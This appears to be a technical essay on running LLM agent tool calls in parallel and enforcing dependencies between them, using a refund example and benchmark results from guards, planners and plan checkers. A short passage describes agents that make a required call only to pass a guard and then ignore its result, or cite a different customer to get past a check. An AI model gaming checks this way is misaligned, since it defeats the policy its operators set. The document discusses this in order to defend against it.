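| Movies | LLaMA-2 70B | 70.6% | not available | 77.8% (2.82×) |
| ParallelQA | GPT-4 Turbo | 89.1% | 87.3% (1.86×) | 89.4% (2.15×) |
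| ParallelQA | LLaMA-2 70B | 59.6% | not available | 68.1% (2.27×) |

The paper's abstract reports that LLMCompiler is up to 3.7 times as fast and about 9% more accurate, but these results come from different tasks and models. The speedup is from the movie task with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the accuracy gain is from ParallelQA with LLaMA-2. On ParallelQA with GPT-4 Turbo, accuracy hardly changed.

Planning (1.88 s) and writing the answer (1.62 s) took well over half of LLMCompiler's 5.5 s, so running the eight movie searches in parallel didn't make the task eight times as fast.

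With GPT-3.5 Turbo, ReAct stopped before searching for all eight movies in about 85% of cases, while LLMCompiler completed all eight searches in 99%. A prompt telling ReAct not to stop early raised its accuracy from 68.6% to the 72.5% in the table, but it still skipped some searches. With LLaMA-2, ReAct also repeated the same call in about 20% of the ParallelQA examples.

Asking the model to list all its calls in advance seems to prevent many omissions, even without a dependency graph. None of the eight searches depends on another, and OpenAI's parallel calls were just as accurate.

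On WebShop, a simulated online store, planning with LLMCompiler raised GPT-4's success rate from 35.2% with ReAct to 55.6%, but increased the average time from 19.9 s to 26.7 s. ReAct tended to choose a product before looking at enough options, while LLMCompiler opened all ten search results and compared them.

The planner rarely got the dependencies wrong. Of 36 failures on ParallelQA, only 3 came from the plan, and most of the others came from the arithmetic tool or the final answer. But ParallelQA's graphs are much easier to plan than the refund's. Its tools only search and calculate, so every dependency is a data dependency and appears as a placeholder. In a plan for the refund, `issue_refund` would have placeholders for the charge but none for the unlocked account or the policy, so the dispatcher would start it as soon as B finished. Leaving out those two arrows wouldn't make the refund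 faster, because C and G normally finish before B.

The models in these tests date from 2023, and current models emit independent calls together without a separate planner. A comparison with OpenAI's parallel calls is therefore closer to the choice developers face today. LLMCompiler was 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast as those calls.

### Writing while calls run

In LLMCompiler, calls can run while the planner is still writing, but the model doesn't receive the results until later. *Asynchronous LLM Function Calling* (Gim, Lee and Zhong, 2024) presents AsyncLM, a system that lets the model receive results as it writes. Each call starts as soon as the model has finished writing it, and the model goes straight on to the next one. When a result arrives, the system inserts it into the text the model is writing, but never in the middle of a call. If the model has nothing useful left to write, it emits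 a marker that pauses it until the next result.

For example, suppose the model takes 0.3 s to write each of the calls B, D and G. If the harness waits for all three and then runs them in parallel, they finish after 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 s. If it starts each call as soon as the model has written it, they all finish after 1.2 s when B comes first, but after 1.7 s when B comes last, because B takes 0.8 s to run.

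AsyncLM therefore trains the model to write the longest ready call first. Gim and colleagues prove that this order is optimal when the calls are independent, but it may not be when they aren't. In their three-call example, a is the shortest, b is longer, and c is the longest but depends on a. The rule picks b, a, c, although a, c, b would be faster. In the refund with two slots, the same rule would start D before G and take 0.2 s longer. In Gim and colleagues' tests with dependencies, longest-first was still 8% faster on average than a random choice.

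On tasks that each combined three unrelated jobs, with one to five dependent calls per job, AsyncLM was up to 5.4 times as fast as making one call at a time, compared with 3.2 times for ordinary parallel calls. These figures are for GPT-4o and come from an emulation based on typical text-generation speeds. A version built on OpenAI's real interface was slower than ordinary parallel calls, because every inserted result required a new request. The full system, running locally with a small Llama model, was 2.4 times as fast as making one call at a time. In all the speed tests, the prompt included the correct calls so that the model's mistakes wouldn't distort the timings.

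A separate test without this help measured correctness, including the order of the calls. GPT-4o scored 57.8% with ordinary calls and 59.6% with AsyncLM, while GPT-4o mini fell from 55.1% to 41.4%. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters fell from 17.0% to 5.5% with prompting alone, but scored about 66% with either method after training on this format. So AsyncLM makes agents faster but not more accurate, and smaller models need training to use it without losing accuracy.

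### Training models to write the graph

Planning in advance works only if the model gets the graph right. *OrchDAG* (Lu, Liu and Dong, 2025) tested whether models do, using generated requests whose correct graphs were already known. It made the graphs hard to infer from the documentation by giving one function's output a different name from the input it feeds, and by including irrelevant functions in the list.

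A prediction counted as correct only if the entire graph was right. With three worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o got 24% of the graphs right, Claude 4 got 22%, and Qwen2.5-7B got 3%. These models are now old, but their results are far worse than LLMCompiler's three planning errors would suggest.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward for partly correct graphs. The reward uses the edit distance between two graphs, which is the number of calls and arrows one has to add, remove or change to turn one into the other:

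reward = 1 − distance(predicted, correct) / (distance(predicted, empty) + distance(correct, empty))

After training, the model produced correct graphs for about 40% of single-message requests, but only 16% to 35% of follow-up requests, depending on the type of follow-up. Training with an all-or-nothing reward had produced no correct graphs after 15 steps, presumably because the model never succeeded by chance and so had nothing to learn from.

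This reward weights all arrows equally. Suppose a model predicts the refund graph correctly but omits C→E. If each edit counts as one, building the correct graph from nothing takes 15 edits (7 calls and 8 arrows) and building the predicted one takes 14. The two graphs differ by one edit, so the reward is 1 − 1/(15 + 14), or about 0.97. A model that instead adds the harmless arrow G→B also gets about 0.97, although only the omission can let the agent send a refund before it has the policy.

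*OrchDAG* measures whether the plan is correct but does not report speedup. It also leaves out what Lu, Liu and Dong call implicit dependencies, such as those between file operations. Many state dependencies are implicit in this sense.

In *GAP*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions using dependency graphs. To find the populations of the capitals of France and Germany, for example, the model plans four searches, looking up both capitals at once and then both populations. The searches run in waves, so the search for the population of Paris can't start until the system has found Berlin as well as Paris.

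They first trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 7,000 examples written by GPT-4o, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. The main benefit was speed. On HotpotQA, the model needed 1.78 rounds per question, compared with 2.27 for AFM-RL-3B, the best earlier model of that size, and processed a batch of questions in 168 s instead of 248 s. Its accuracy on four sets of multi-step questions averaged only 0.9 percentage points higher, and was slightly lower on one of them.

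### Parallel calls that ignore dependencies

The best evidence on whether dependencies matter when calls run in parallel comes from ParaAgent, the 4-billion-parameter model that Yue and colleagues trained with layered rewards. It first searches a large library for several kinds of tool at once, then writes a dependency graph for the tools it has found and calls them in waves. If a tool is missing or doesn't work, it goes back to searching.

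The main test was ToolBench, a benchmark with 765 tasks. Yue and colleagues compared other models working one call at a time with the same models making parallel calls without planning the dependencies. These are the shares of tasks completed within two tries, averaged over three groups of tasks:

| Model | One call at a time | Parallel calls without a graph |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 55.5% |
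| Qwen3-32B | 41.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.9% | 29.3% |

Parallel calls helped GPT-4.1 slightly but made Qwen3-32B much worse. ParaAgent, which starts from Qwen3-4B, reached 59.9%. It averaged fewer than four rounds per task, while the best other method based on Qwen3-4B averaged 19.5.

ParaAgent and GPT-4.1 with parallel calls both complete about 60% of tasks if every task counts equally. The averages favor ParaAgent because they give each group of tasks the same weight, so the smallest group, with 61 tasks, counts as much as the largest. GPT-4.1 did better on the 474 tasks that need a single tool (62.9% against 58.4%), while ParaAgent did better on the 291 that need several, which is where dependencies arise.

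Yue and colleagues also retrained ParaAgent without the reward for its plans and how it carried them out. Success on the first try fell from 49.7% to 44.6% on ToolBench and from 24% to 18% on API-Bank, a benchmark with only 50 tasks. The agent also used slightly fewer rounds. Yue and colleagues suggest that it may have made dependent calls in the same round, before their inputs were ready, which would save time but lead to incorrect results. A language model simulated the tools during training, so real services might produce different errors.

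An ordinary program can also decide whether parallel work is worthwhile. *SquidAgent* (2026) does this for teams of agents that write software. Before several agents can work at once, a lead agent has to write down shared conventions, which takes time and tokens. For each wave of tasks, the program compares the resources needed to do them one by one with those needed to write the conventions and do the longest task. It runs the tasks in parallel only if that takes far fewer resources, and the lead agent can't skip or override the calculation.

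### New errors from parallel calls

Writes that run in parallel can leave a system in an inconsistent state, according to the survey *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026). Calls that work correctly on their own can still interfere with each other, usually without producing an error.

Two writes can conflict when they change the same record. Suppose the shop has a function that replaces a customer's entire record. The agent reads the record once and requests two updates in the same response, one with a new phone number and one with a new address. Each update contains the old value of the other field, so whichever runs second erases the first change. Running them one after the other doesn't help, because the agent wrote both from the same read. It should make both changes in one call, or read the record again after the first update and before writing the second.

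Whether the harness can repair writes that ran in the wrong order depends on the type of write. *CoAgent* (2026) distinguishes writes that set a value from writes that build on what is already there. If two calls set a contact preference in the wrong order, the harness can repeat the one that should have come last, but repeating a call that creates an entry would create a second entry.

A read can also finish before the write it is meant to check. Suppose the agent requests a refund and, in the same response, lists the charges again to check that the refund worked. If the list comes back first, it shows the charge as still open, and the agent may refund it again. The dependency graph needs an arrow from the refund to the second listing of charges. *CoAgent* explains that this kind of error lasts because a result stays unchanged in the model's context, so the model keeps using the old value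 until a new read provides another.

Finally, a result can make the rest of the plan wrong. Suppose `list_charges` finishes at 1.2 s and shows only one charge. The refund's last prerequisite has succeeded, so a dispatcher that only counts prerequisites starts the refund immediately. The dispatcher needs an instruction to stop in this case and ask the model for a new plan.

Stopping at 1.2 s would still be too late for `unlock_account`, which the 2.7 s schedule runs between 0.4 s and 0.7 s, so the customer's account would be unlocked for no reason. The harness can prevent this by holding back G until the agent has seen the charges and the policy. The services then take 3.0 s instead of 2.7 s, plus the time for one more response from the model. This seems well worth it for a support agent, since the customer will hardly notice the delay.

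### Ordering tasks by what they read and write

Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027), in *Tracking State Footprints*, which they posted in October 2026, measured how much such conflicts matter for teams of coding agents. A task's footprint is everything it reads and writes, including files, outside services and the agent's own context. Two tasks conflict if one writes something that the other reads or writes, which is the same test as Bernstein's conditions. The study compares four ways of running a plan:

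- Sequential execution runs one task at a time.
- Uncoordinated execution runs as much as possible at once and relaxes the planned order.
- Task-ordered execution runs tasks in parallel but follows the arrows in the plan.
- Conflict-ordered execution also puts every pair of conflicting tasks in order.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 worked on four tasks from real software projects, with results averaged over five runs. The most informative task was to remove an outdated option from Django, a framework for building websites. In the plan, one agent changes the core code, and then three agents update the parts of the program that use it.

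This plan contains two hidden conflicts. Two of the three agents edit the same test file, and one version overwrites the other. The tests still pass, although part of the intended set-up never runs. Another agent relies on a value that the first agent deleted. It starts after the first agent finishes, as the plan requires, but the plan doesn't record that the agent needs this value. This conflict appears only in the final tests.

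Sequential execution completed this task without errors. Task-ordered execution was about 40% faster but produced incorrect code. Mraz and colleagues then gave the failed plan back to the planner, which found the missing dependencies and wrote a conflict-ordered plan. That plan was correct with both models, ran 1.23 times as fast as sequential execution, and used a similar number of tokens.

So about half of the faster plan's time saving came from ignoring real dependencies. The planner also had to study a failed run to find the conflicts, so a job done only once includes the time for both runs. If sequential execution takes 100 minutes, the failed run takes about 60 and the repaired one about 81, for a total of about 141. The repaired plan saves time overall only if the shop or software team can reuse it for similar jobs.

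The method of execution mattered less in the other three tasks. In one, the instructions already contained all the important dependencies, and even uncoordinated agents repaired their early mistakes. They finished up to 2.4 times as fast for about 26% less money. The other two tasks had vaguer instructions. Every planner wrote a faulty plan for them, and no method of execution fixed the problem.

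Mraz and colleagues argue that better models won't remove the need for coordination, because each agent can do its own part correctly and the combined result can still be wrong. The experiments support this only in part, because Opus wrote plans with fewer tasks than Haiku, and these led to fewer conflicts. The experiments also covered only four tasks, and agents that edit files for minutes at a time have more chances to interfere with each other than API calls that take a second.

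## Checking prerequisites before a call runs

A dispatcher needs a plan before it can start, but a support agent often has to see one result before it can choose the next call. A developer can leave that choice to the agent and still enforce the dependencies. The table shows four ways to do this, and what happens under each if the agent tries to issue the refund (E) before it has read the refund policy (C):

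| Method | What happens to E | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A guard in the harness | the guard refuses the call and names C as missing | the agent calls C and ignores the result |
| A token that only C returns | the service rejects the call, because the agent has no valid token | the agent calls C and ignores the result |
| A planner that uses declared preconditions | the plan puts C first, and the harness refuses E until C has succeeded | if nobody declared the rule, the plan leaves C out |
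| A second model that checks the plan | the model sends the plan back before any call runs | the model misses the rule, or the agent departs from the plan |

### Guards

A guard checks each call before the harness runs it. When the agent calls for the refund (E), the guard searches the trace for a successful policy lookup (C). If there is none, the harness returns an error such as "Refund not issued: call `get_refund_policy` first" instead of forwarding the refund to the payment service. The agent can then read the policy and try again, and the trace might be A, B, D, G, E (refused), C, E, F.

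American Express's *Improving Correctness in Agentic AI with Execution Guardrails* (2026) describes a guard like this for workflows such as verifying an identity, validating an account, approving a transaction and then executing the transfer. The guard also limits how often the agent can repeat a call. The article reports no measurements.

A simple guard can wrongly allow E when the model requests C and E in the same response. If the harness runs C first, the guard finds a successful C in the trace and allows E, even though the model wrote the refund call before receiving the policy. The guard should therefore count only results that the model had already received when it wrote the call.

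Guards can also check whether a condition still holds. *LeanGuard* supports rules that something happened earlier, that it was true at the previous relevant event, or that a condition has held since an earlier event. The last kind suits the locked account, because someone may have locked it again after it was unlocked. LeanGuard also takes a snapshot of the service's data before each decision. A guard that does this can catch a stale read, such as when a colleague refunds a charge after the agent has listed it.

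LeanGuard's tests on τ²-bench used five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The agents made at least 33 writes that the guard's rules forbid when they ran without it, and none when they ran with it. The guard refused 1,702 calls. In 411 of them, a required earlier event was missing, usually customer authentication or a record lookup. However, 164 of those 411 calls broke no rules other than two that are stricter than the benchmark's policy, so the guard may have refused some legitimate calls.

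When a guard refuses a call, naming the missing prerequisite seems to help. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without a guard, 68.9% when the guard refused calls without giving a reason, and 70.9% when it named the broken rule and added a hint. Only the drop to 68.9% was statistically significant. Agents often repeated the same call when they got no reason. The 2-billion-parameter model made 271 refused calls across 141 different actions without reasons, compared with 144 across 104 with them.

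Across all five models, agents later met the missing requirement and completed the action in 5.5% of cases without reasons and 9.1% of cases with them. Both rates are low, partly because the policy never allows some of the refused actions.

### Turning a written policy into guards

A long policy may need dozens of guards, and someone has to write them. ToolGuard, by Zwerdling and colleagues, uses a language model to turn a policy document into guard code for each function. It then generates examples of allowed and forbidden calls, and rewrites the code until it passes tests based on them.

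Later papers disagree on what these guards can check. According to *PolicyGuard* (2026), ToolGuard's code doesn't receive the conversation history, so it can't check whether the agent followed a procedure. But *PolicyGuide*, a separate paper, lists ToolGuard among the systems that can use the history. For the refund, a guard without the history could query the service to check whether the account is unlocked, but it couldn't check whether the agent had read the policy.

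Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, studied what goes wrong when a model extracts such rules. Their system turns each sentence of a policy into candidate rules, and an ordinary program then checks those against the list of functions. In τ²-bench, the program repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidates for the airline and 7 of 53 for the shop because they couldn't work as written. After the program also merged duplicates and dropped candidates that appeared in too few extraction runs, 10 airline rules and 5 shop rules remained.

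One of the shop's candidate rules required the agent to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. This also blocked the two lookups that perform the authentication, so no conversation could get past the first call. In the refund example, a rule like "read the refund policy before any other call" would cause the same problem if it also guarded `get_refund_policy`. The program repairs such a rule by removing the functions that satisfy it from the list of functions the rule guards.

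Two rules can also block each other. If each rule guards the function that satisfies the other, neither function can ever run, even though each rule passes the check by itself. NOMOS doesn't detect this, but a developer could find it by drawing the rules as a dependency graph and looking for loops.

A rule can also work as written but get the policy wrong. One telecom policy tells the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The rule extracted from it blocked payment requests when a bill was overdue, which is when the agent should send them. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying old runs in which an agent without guards had completed the task. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in those runs. This test is easy to run for any company that already keeps traces.

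With the finished guards, the share of writes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop, using a 26-billion-parameter model as the agent. For the airline, the agent also made 116 writes instead of 353. Its success rate there didn't improve significantly on a single try, but its chance of succeeding every time in two, three or four tries did.

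### Requiring a token from the earlier call

A developer can also enforce C→E by changing the functions so that `get_refund_policy` returns an extra value, `policy_token`, and `issue_refund` requires it as an argument. This turns the policy dependency into a data dependency that appears in the schema given to the model. An agent that calls E before C has no token. If it leaves out the argument, the call doesn't fit the schema, and if it makes up a token, the payment service rejects the call.

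The schema checks only that the token is a string, so the service has to check its value. The token should be long and random so that a made-up value can't match by chance, as made-up version numbers sometimes did in tests by Zheng and colleagues. It should also expire after a while and be valid for only one customer and one refund, or the agent could reuse a token from an earlier conversation. LeanGuard similarly ties a customer's confirmation to one exact call, with its arguments and the current state of the data, and lets the agent use it only once.

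Unlike a simple guard, a token works even when the model requests C and E in the same response, because the model doesn't have the token yet when it writes E. But the developer has to control `issue_refund` or put another function in front of it. A token is poorly suited to G→E, since someone could lock the account again after the agent received the token. The service should check the lock itself when the refund request arrives.

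### Calls made only to pass the check

An agent might call `get_refund_policy`, ignore the result and issue a refund that the policy forbids. Neither a token nor a guard that only checks that the call was made prevents this. This could matter a good deal, because in the tests by Lin and colleagues, agents that acted without a decisive record had nearly always called the function that normally returns such records.

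A stricter guard also checks what the earlier call returned. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that must identify a customer before it opens an order. The rule requires that an earlier call to `find_user_id_by_email` found a user, that the order exists and that it belongs to that user, so the agent can't get past the guard by looking up a different customer.

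Their system, Agent-C, checks each call while the model is generating it. If the call would break a rule, the system makes the model generate another. With commercial models, which don't expose enough of the generation process, it has the model rewrite the whole call. On τ-bench's shop and airline tasks, these were the results:

| Model | Followed the rules, unguarded | Followed the rules, Agent-C | Success, unguarded | Success, Agent-C |
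|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

The 100% follows from the design, because the system blocks any call that breaks a rule, and it doesn't show that the rules cover the whole policy. A task counts as a success only if the agent also complied, so some of that gain may come from runs that would have reached the right result anyway.

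For the refund, the guard could require that C succeeded for the customer's country and that the charge is less than 30 days old. The guard would then enforce the refund policy, so a late refund would fail even if the agent had not understood the policy. This is the strongest protection against an agent that makes the required calls without using their results, but it works only for rules that a program can evaluate. It can't decide whether a customer's reason for asking late is good enough, because that takes judgment.

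*PolicyGuard* uses a second language model for such cases. Before each write, the model reads the whole conversation and compares the call with a checklist for that function. It then allows the call or blocks it and explains what to do. This takes extra time. When Yu and colleagues built their own version to compare with NOMOS, it made 347 extra model calls over 250 airline conversations, and the conversations took 74% longer on average. The second model can also make mistakes.

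A workflow may break a rule even if every call in it passes its check. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) identifies four ways this can happen, including a series of actions whose total exceeds a limit. For example, if refunds above $100 need a manager's approval, an agent could issue two $90 refunds to the same customer without approval. To catch this, the guard has to add up the customer's refunds as well as check that the required calls came first.

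### Planning from declared preconditions

A guard waits for the agent to propose a bad call. A planner can work out the missing calls in advance. Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, built a system that does this in five steps:

1. A program turns each function into an action like those in STRIPS. The function's required inputs become preconditions and its outputs become effects. Developers can add other preconditions and effects by hand.
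2. A language model lists the results that the user wants, without planning how to get them.
3. A search program finds the shortest sequence of actions that produces those results.
4. A language model carries out the plan one call at a time. It can't write argument values itself. For each argument, it has to cite a passage from the conversation or a field in an earlier result, and a program copies or converts the value.
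5. The program checks the preconditions before every call. After a call that should deliver one of the requested results, a language model checks whether it did. If a call fails or the rest of the plan no longer works, the search runs again.

Suppose a user wants Monday's weather in Paris and Nice and Tuesday's weather in Nice. The planner tracks whether coordinates are available but not which city they belong to, so it plans one city lookup, one date lookup and three forecasts. While carrying out the plan, the language model adds a second city lookup and a second date lookup, bringing the total to seven calls. The program accepts an addition only if the rest of the plan remains valid.

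If a developer has declared that `issue_refund` requires "refund policy read", the planner puts `get_refund_policy` before `issue_refund`, and the program blocks the refund until the policy call has succeeded. Without that declaration, the system could do worse than an ordinary agent, which might read the policy anyway. The shortest plan leaves out both `get_refund_policy` and `unlock_account` because neither supplies an input to another function. The language model couldn't add them as supporting calls either, because the program accepts only supporting calls that help meet a declared precondition.

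Citing a source for every argument prevents the agent from inventing a `charge_id`, but not from citing the wrong charge. The system doesn't check whether an argument refers to the right thing until after the call, which is too late if the call issues a refund.

Shrestha and colleagues compared the system with a plain agent that had the same functions. ComplexFuncBench consists of travel requests. The ToolSandbox figures are average scores out of 100, and the others are percentages of tasks solved in at least two of three runs:

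| Model | ToolSandbox | ComplexFuncBench | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-bench retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.3 → 81.2 | 47.6 → 58.0 | 34.0 → 52.0 | 47.4 → 61.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.6 → 83.1 | 53.2 → 64.0 | 48.0 → 62.0 | 33.3 → 44.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 72.4 → 86.3 | 60.8 → 66.0 | 56.5 → 62.5 | 64.9 → 73.7 |

With GPT-OSS-20B, the system used 1.3 to 1.6 times as many tokens as the plain agent. Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gains, because a plain agent that used a similar number of tokens to check its own work improved by only 3.0 to 6.1 points. A version of LLMCompiler, which also plans in advance but uses a language model to do so, did worse than the plain agent on three of the four benchmarks.

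The most informative results come from ToolSandbox's state dependencies, such as turning on cellular service before sending a message. The researchers had written these rules down by hand, so they could give the same rules to different agents, all using GPT-OSS-20B:

| Agent | Score on state dependencies |
|---|---|
| Plain agent | 62.8 |
| Plain agent with the rules in its prompt | 79.6 |
| Planner that ignores what a call undoes | 89.5 |
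| Full planner | 98.4 |

Telling the agent the rules closed about half of the gap, and having a program apply them closed the rest. The full planner also did better than one that used the same dependencies but ignored delete effects, such as when one call turns off a setting that a later call needs.

Using a search program instead of a language model to plan may help less as models improve. When Shrestha and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B write the plans instead of a search program, scores fell by 4.4 to 16.8 points. With GPT-5 mini, the change ranged from a gain of 0.1 points to a loss of 4.8. GPT-OSS-20B's plans failed the validity check in 23% of turns, compared with 4% for GPT-5 mini's.

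### Checking the plan with a second model

Rezaeian and colleagues tested whether a second model can find mistakes in a plan before the agent acts on it. They compared four agents:

- The ReAct agent makes one call at a time without a plan.
- The planning agent writes a plan first but doesn't have to follow it.
- The agent with an unchecked plan gets the plan as an instruction to follow.
- The agent with a checked plan also gets it as an instruction, but only after a second model has approved it.

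The second model checks that the functions exist, that the arguments fit their schemas, that every value has a source, and that each step's stated preconditions hold. If it finds a mistake, it reports the first bad step and the planner revises the plan, up to a limit of five versions. If none passes, the agent goes ahead without an approved plan.

Suppose the plan for the refund is A, B, G, E, C, D, F. The second model should reject the fourth step if the description of `issue_refund` mentions the policy. But it receives only the user's goal, the function descriptions and a summary of the current state, so it could easily approve the plan if the rule is in a separate document. The harness also doesn't stop the agent from departing from an approved plan.

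Each cell below shows the share of runs without an invalid call, followed by the share of tasks completed:

| Model | Agent | BFCL v3 | ToolSandbox | Airline and retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | ReAct | 69% / 61% | 74% / 59% | 95% / 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | Planning | 78% / 78% | 82% / 61% | 94% / 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | Unchecked plan | 47% / 94% | 48% / 69% | 93% / 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | Checked plan | 94% / 94% | 94% / 63% | 93% / 46% |
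| GPT-4.1 | ReAct | 62% / 52% | 72% / 49% | 84% / 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | Planning | 79% / 77% | 81% / 56% | 82% / 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | Unchecked plan | 35% / 93% | 35% / 62% | 79% / 49% |
| GPT-4.1 | Checked plan | 96% / 96% | 96% / 62% | 81% / 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | ReAct | 37% / 27% | 49% / 38% | 52% / 18% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Planning | 60% / 56% | 64% / 49% | 55% / 18% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Unchecked plan | 5% / 74% | 9% / 55% | 60% / 18% |
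| Llama 4 Maverick | Checked plan | 88% / 79% | 80% / 61% | 51% / 14% |

On BFCL, GPT-5.4 completed 94% of tasks with an unchecked plan, but it made an invalid call in 106 of 200 runs. It still completed the task in 88% of those runs. Llama 4 Maverick, the most extreme case, completed 148 of 200 tasks with an unchecked plan, 138 of them after an invalid call.

Checking the plan removed most of the invalid calls on BFCL and ToolSandbox but hardly changed how many tasks the agents completed. For GPT-5.4 on ToolSandbox, the success rate was 6 points lower with the check, though this could be chance. So most of the gain in success rate on BFCL seems to come from following a plan, whether or not it is checked. The check matters most when an invalid call can do damage or leave earlier writes unfinished. If the service rejects the call and the agent recovers, the invalid call mainly wastes time.

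The comparison is weak because each agent attempted each task only once and the checked plan had the benefit of extra computation. The paper doesn't report how much computation the check used on BFCL or ToolSandbox.

### Why checking didn't help on airline and retail tasks

On the airline and retail tasks, checking the plan gave no clear gain with any of the three models. Rezaeian and colleagues ran a separate study on these 164 tasks, in which every version started from the same plan and GPT-5.4 carried it out. The table shows the changes compared with an unchecked plan:

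| Who checked the plan | Runs without an invalid call | Tasks completed | Tokens per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, up to five versions | +0.6 points | 0.0 | +40,700 | +177 s |
| GPT-5.4, one version | −0.6 points | −1.2 points | +700 | +43 s |
| GPT-4.1, up to five versions | 0.0 | −8.5 points | +7,100 | +31 s |
| Nobody, but the agent was told that the plan had passed | 0.0 | −7.3 points | −8,400 | −3 s |

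The most thorough check therefore prevented invalid calls in about one more run out of 164, which is well within the margin of error, and added nearly three minutes per task.

Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that plans become outdated in these tasks. BFCL mostly specifies the work in advance, while an airline or shop customer answers questions and changes the request along the way. Suppose the agent plans to refund one of two charges and asks the customer to confirm, but the customer decides to keep that order and return a different one. The plan's remaining steps are now wrong, even though the plan passed its check.

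The last row of the table fits this explanation. Telling the agent that the plan had passed a check, when nobody had checked it, lowered success by 7.3 points, perhaps because the agent stuck to the plan for too long. The study didn't test this directly.

GPT-5.4 also had little room to improve, since 95% of its ReAct runs contained no invalid call. This explains at most part of the result, because Llama 4 Maverick had plenty of room to improve and did no better with a checked plan.

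If stale plans are the problem, the agent should check again after each result. Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning updates its list of goals after every user message and checks preconditions before every call. It scored 8.8 to 14.0 points higher than the plain agent on τ²-bench's retail tasks. The two studies used different models, and the system has other useful parts, so this comparison is only suggestive.

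### When a prerequisite call fails

A guard can require the agent to read the refund policy first, but the policy service may be down. Without further instructions, agents handle such failures badly. Iannillo and colleagues injected faults into tool calls, in proportions based on the reports they had collected from GitHub. They gave 25 tasks to agents built with three frameworks and two GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters. A language model scored task completion out of 10, and the faults lowered the average score from 8.08 to 3.23. The larger model didn't keep a larger share of its score than the smaller one.

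Agents still finished 88% to 97% of their runs, so the faults mainly lowered the quality of their output. After a faulty result, agents called a different tool 57% of the time, stopped making calls and gave an answer 22% of the time, and retried the same tool 21% of the time. Their response depended heavily on the framework. Agents in a framework that drew up a new plan each round switched tools after 68% of faults, while those using OpenAI's framework stopped and answered after 49%.

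About 91% of the faults in the mix were permanent, so retrying rarely helped. In the reasoning the researchers examined, the model never worked out whether a fault was permanent or temporary. In 38 runs, an agent called the same failing tool at least three times in a row, and in one of those runs it retried 12 times.

The harness is therefore a sensible place to handle failed prerequisites. It can retry a read such as `get_refund_policy` a few times, pausing between attempts. After a timeout, it shouldn't retry a write until it has confirmed whether the first attempt worked. LeanGuard records each write before running it. If the outcome is unknown, it blocks repeats of any write that may happen only once, so the agent can't send a second refund while the first may still be going through.

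If retrying doesn't help, the harness should stop every call that depends on the failed one. The dependency graph shows which calls those are:

| Failed call | Calls to stop | Calls that can still run |
|---|---|---|
| `find_customer` (A) | B, D, G, E, F | C |
| `get_refund_policy` (C) | E, F | A, B, D, G |
| `get_contact_preference` (D) | F | A, B, C, G, E |

If C fails, G can still run, but the harness should hold it back because there is no reason to unlock the account if the refund can't follow. If D fails, the refund can go ahead and a person can notify the customer.

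Sometimes a call fails after the agent has already made a write. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga to handle this problem in long database transactions. The developer splits the work into steps and writes an action to reverse each one. If the fourth step fails, the system reverses the third, second and first, in that order, because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

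Suppose the agent unlocks the account and the payment service then permanently rejects the refund. To undo the unlock, the harness would have to lock the account again, but none of the shop's seven functions does that, so the developer would have to add one. Before relocking the account, the harness should also check that it was locked to begin with and that nobody has since unlocked it for another reason.

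If the refund succeeds but the notice fails, reversing everything would take the money back from the customer because of an undelivered message. A saga can continue forwards instead, so the harness should keep trying to send the notice or pass it to a person. A sent notice can't be reversed, only corrected with another message, which is a good reason to send it last.
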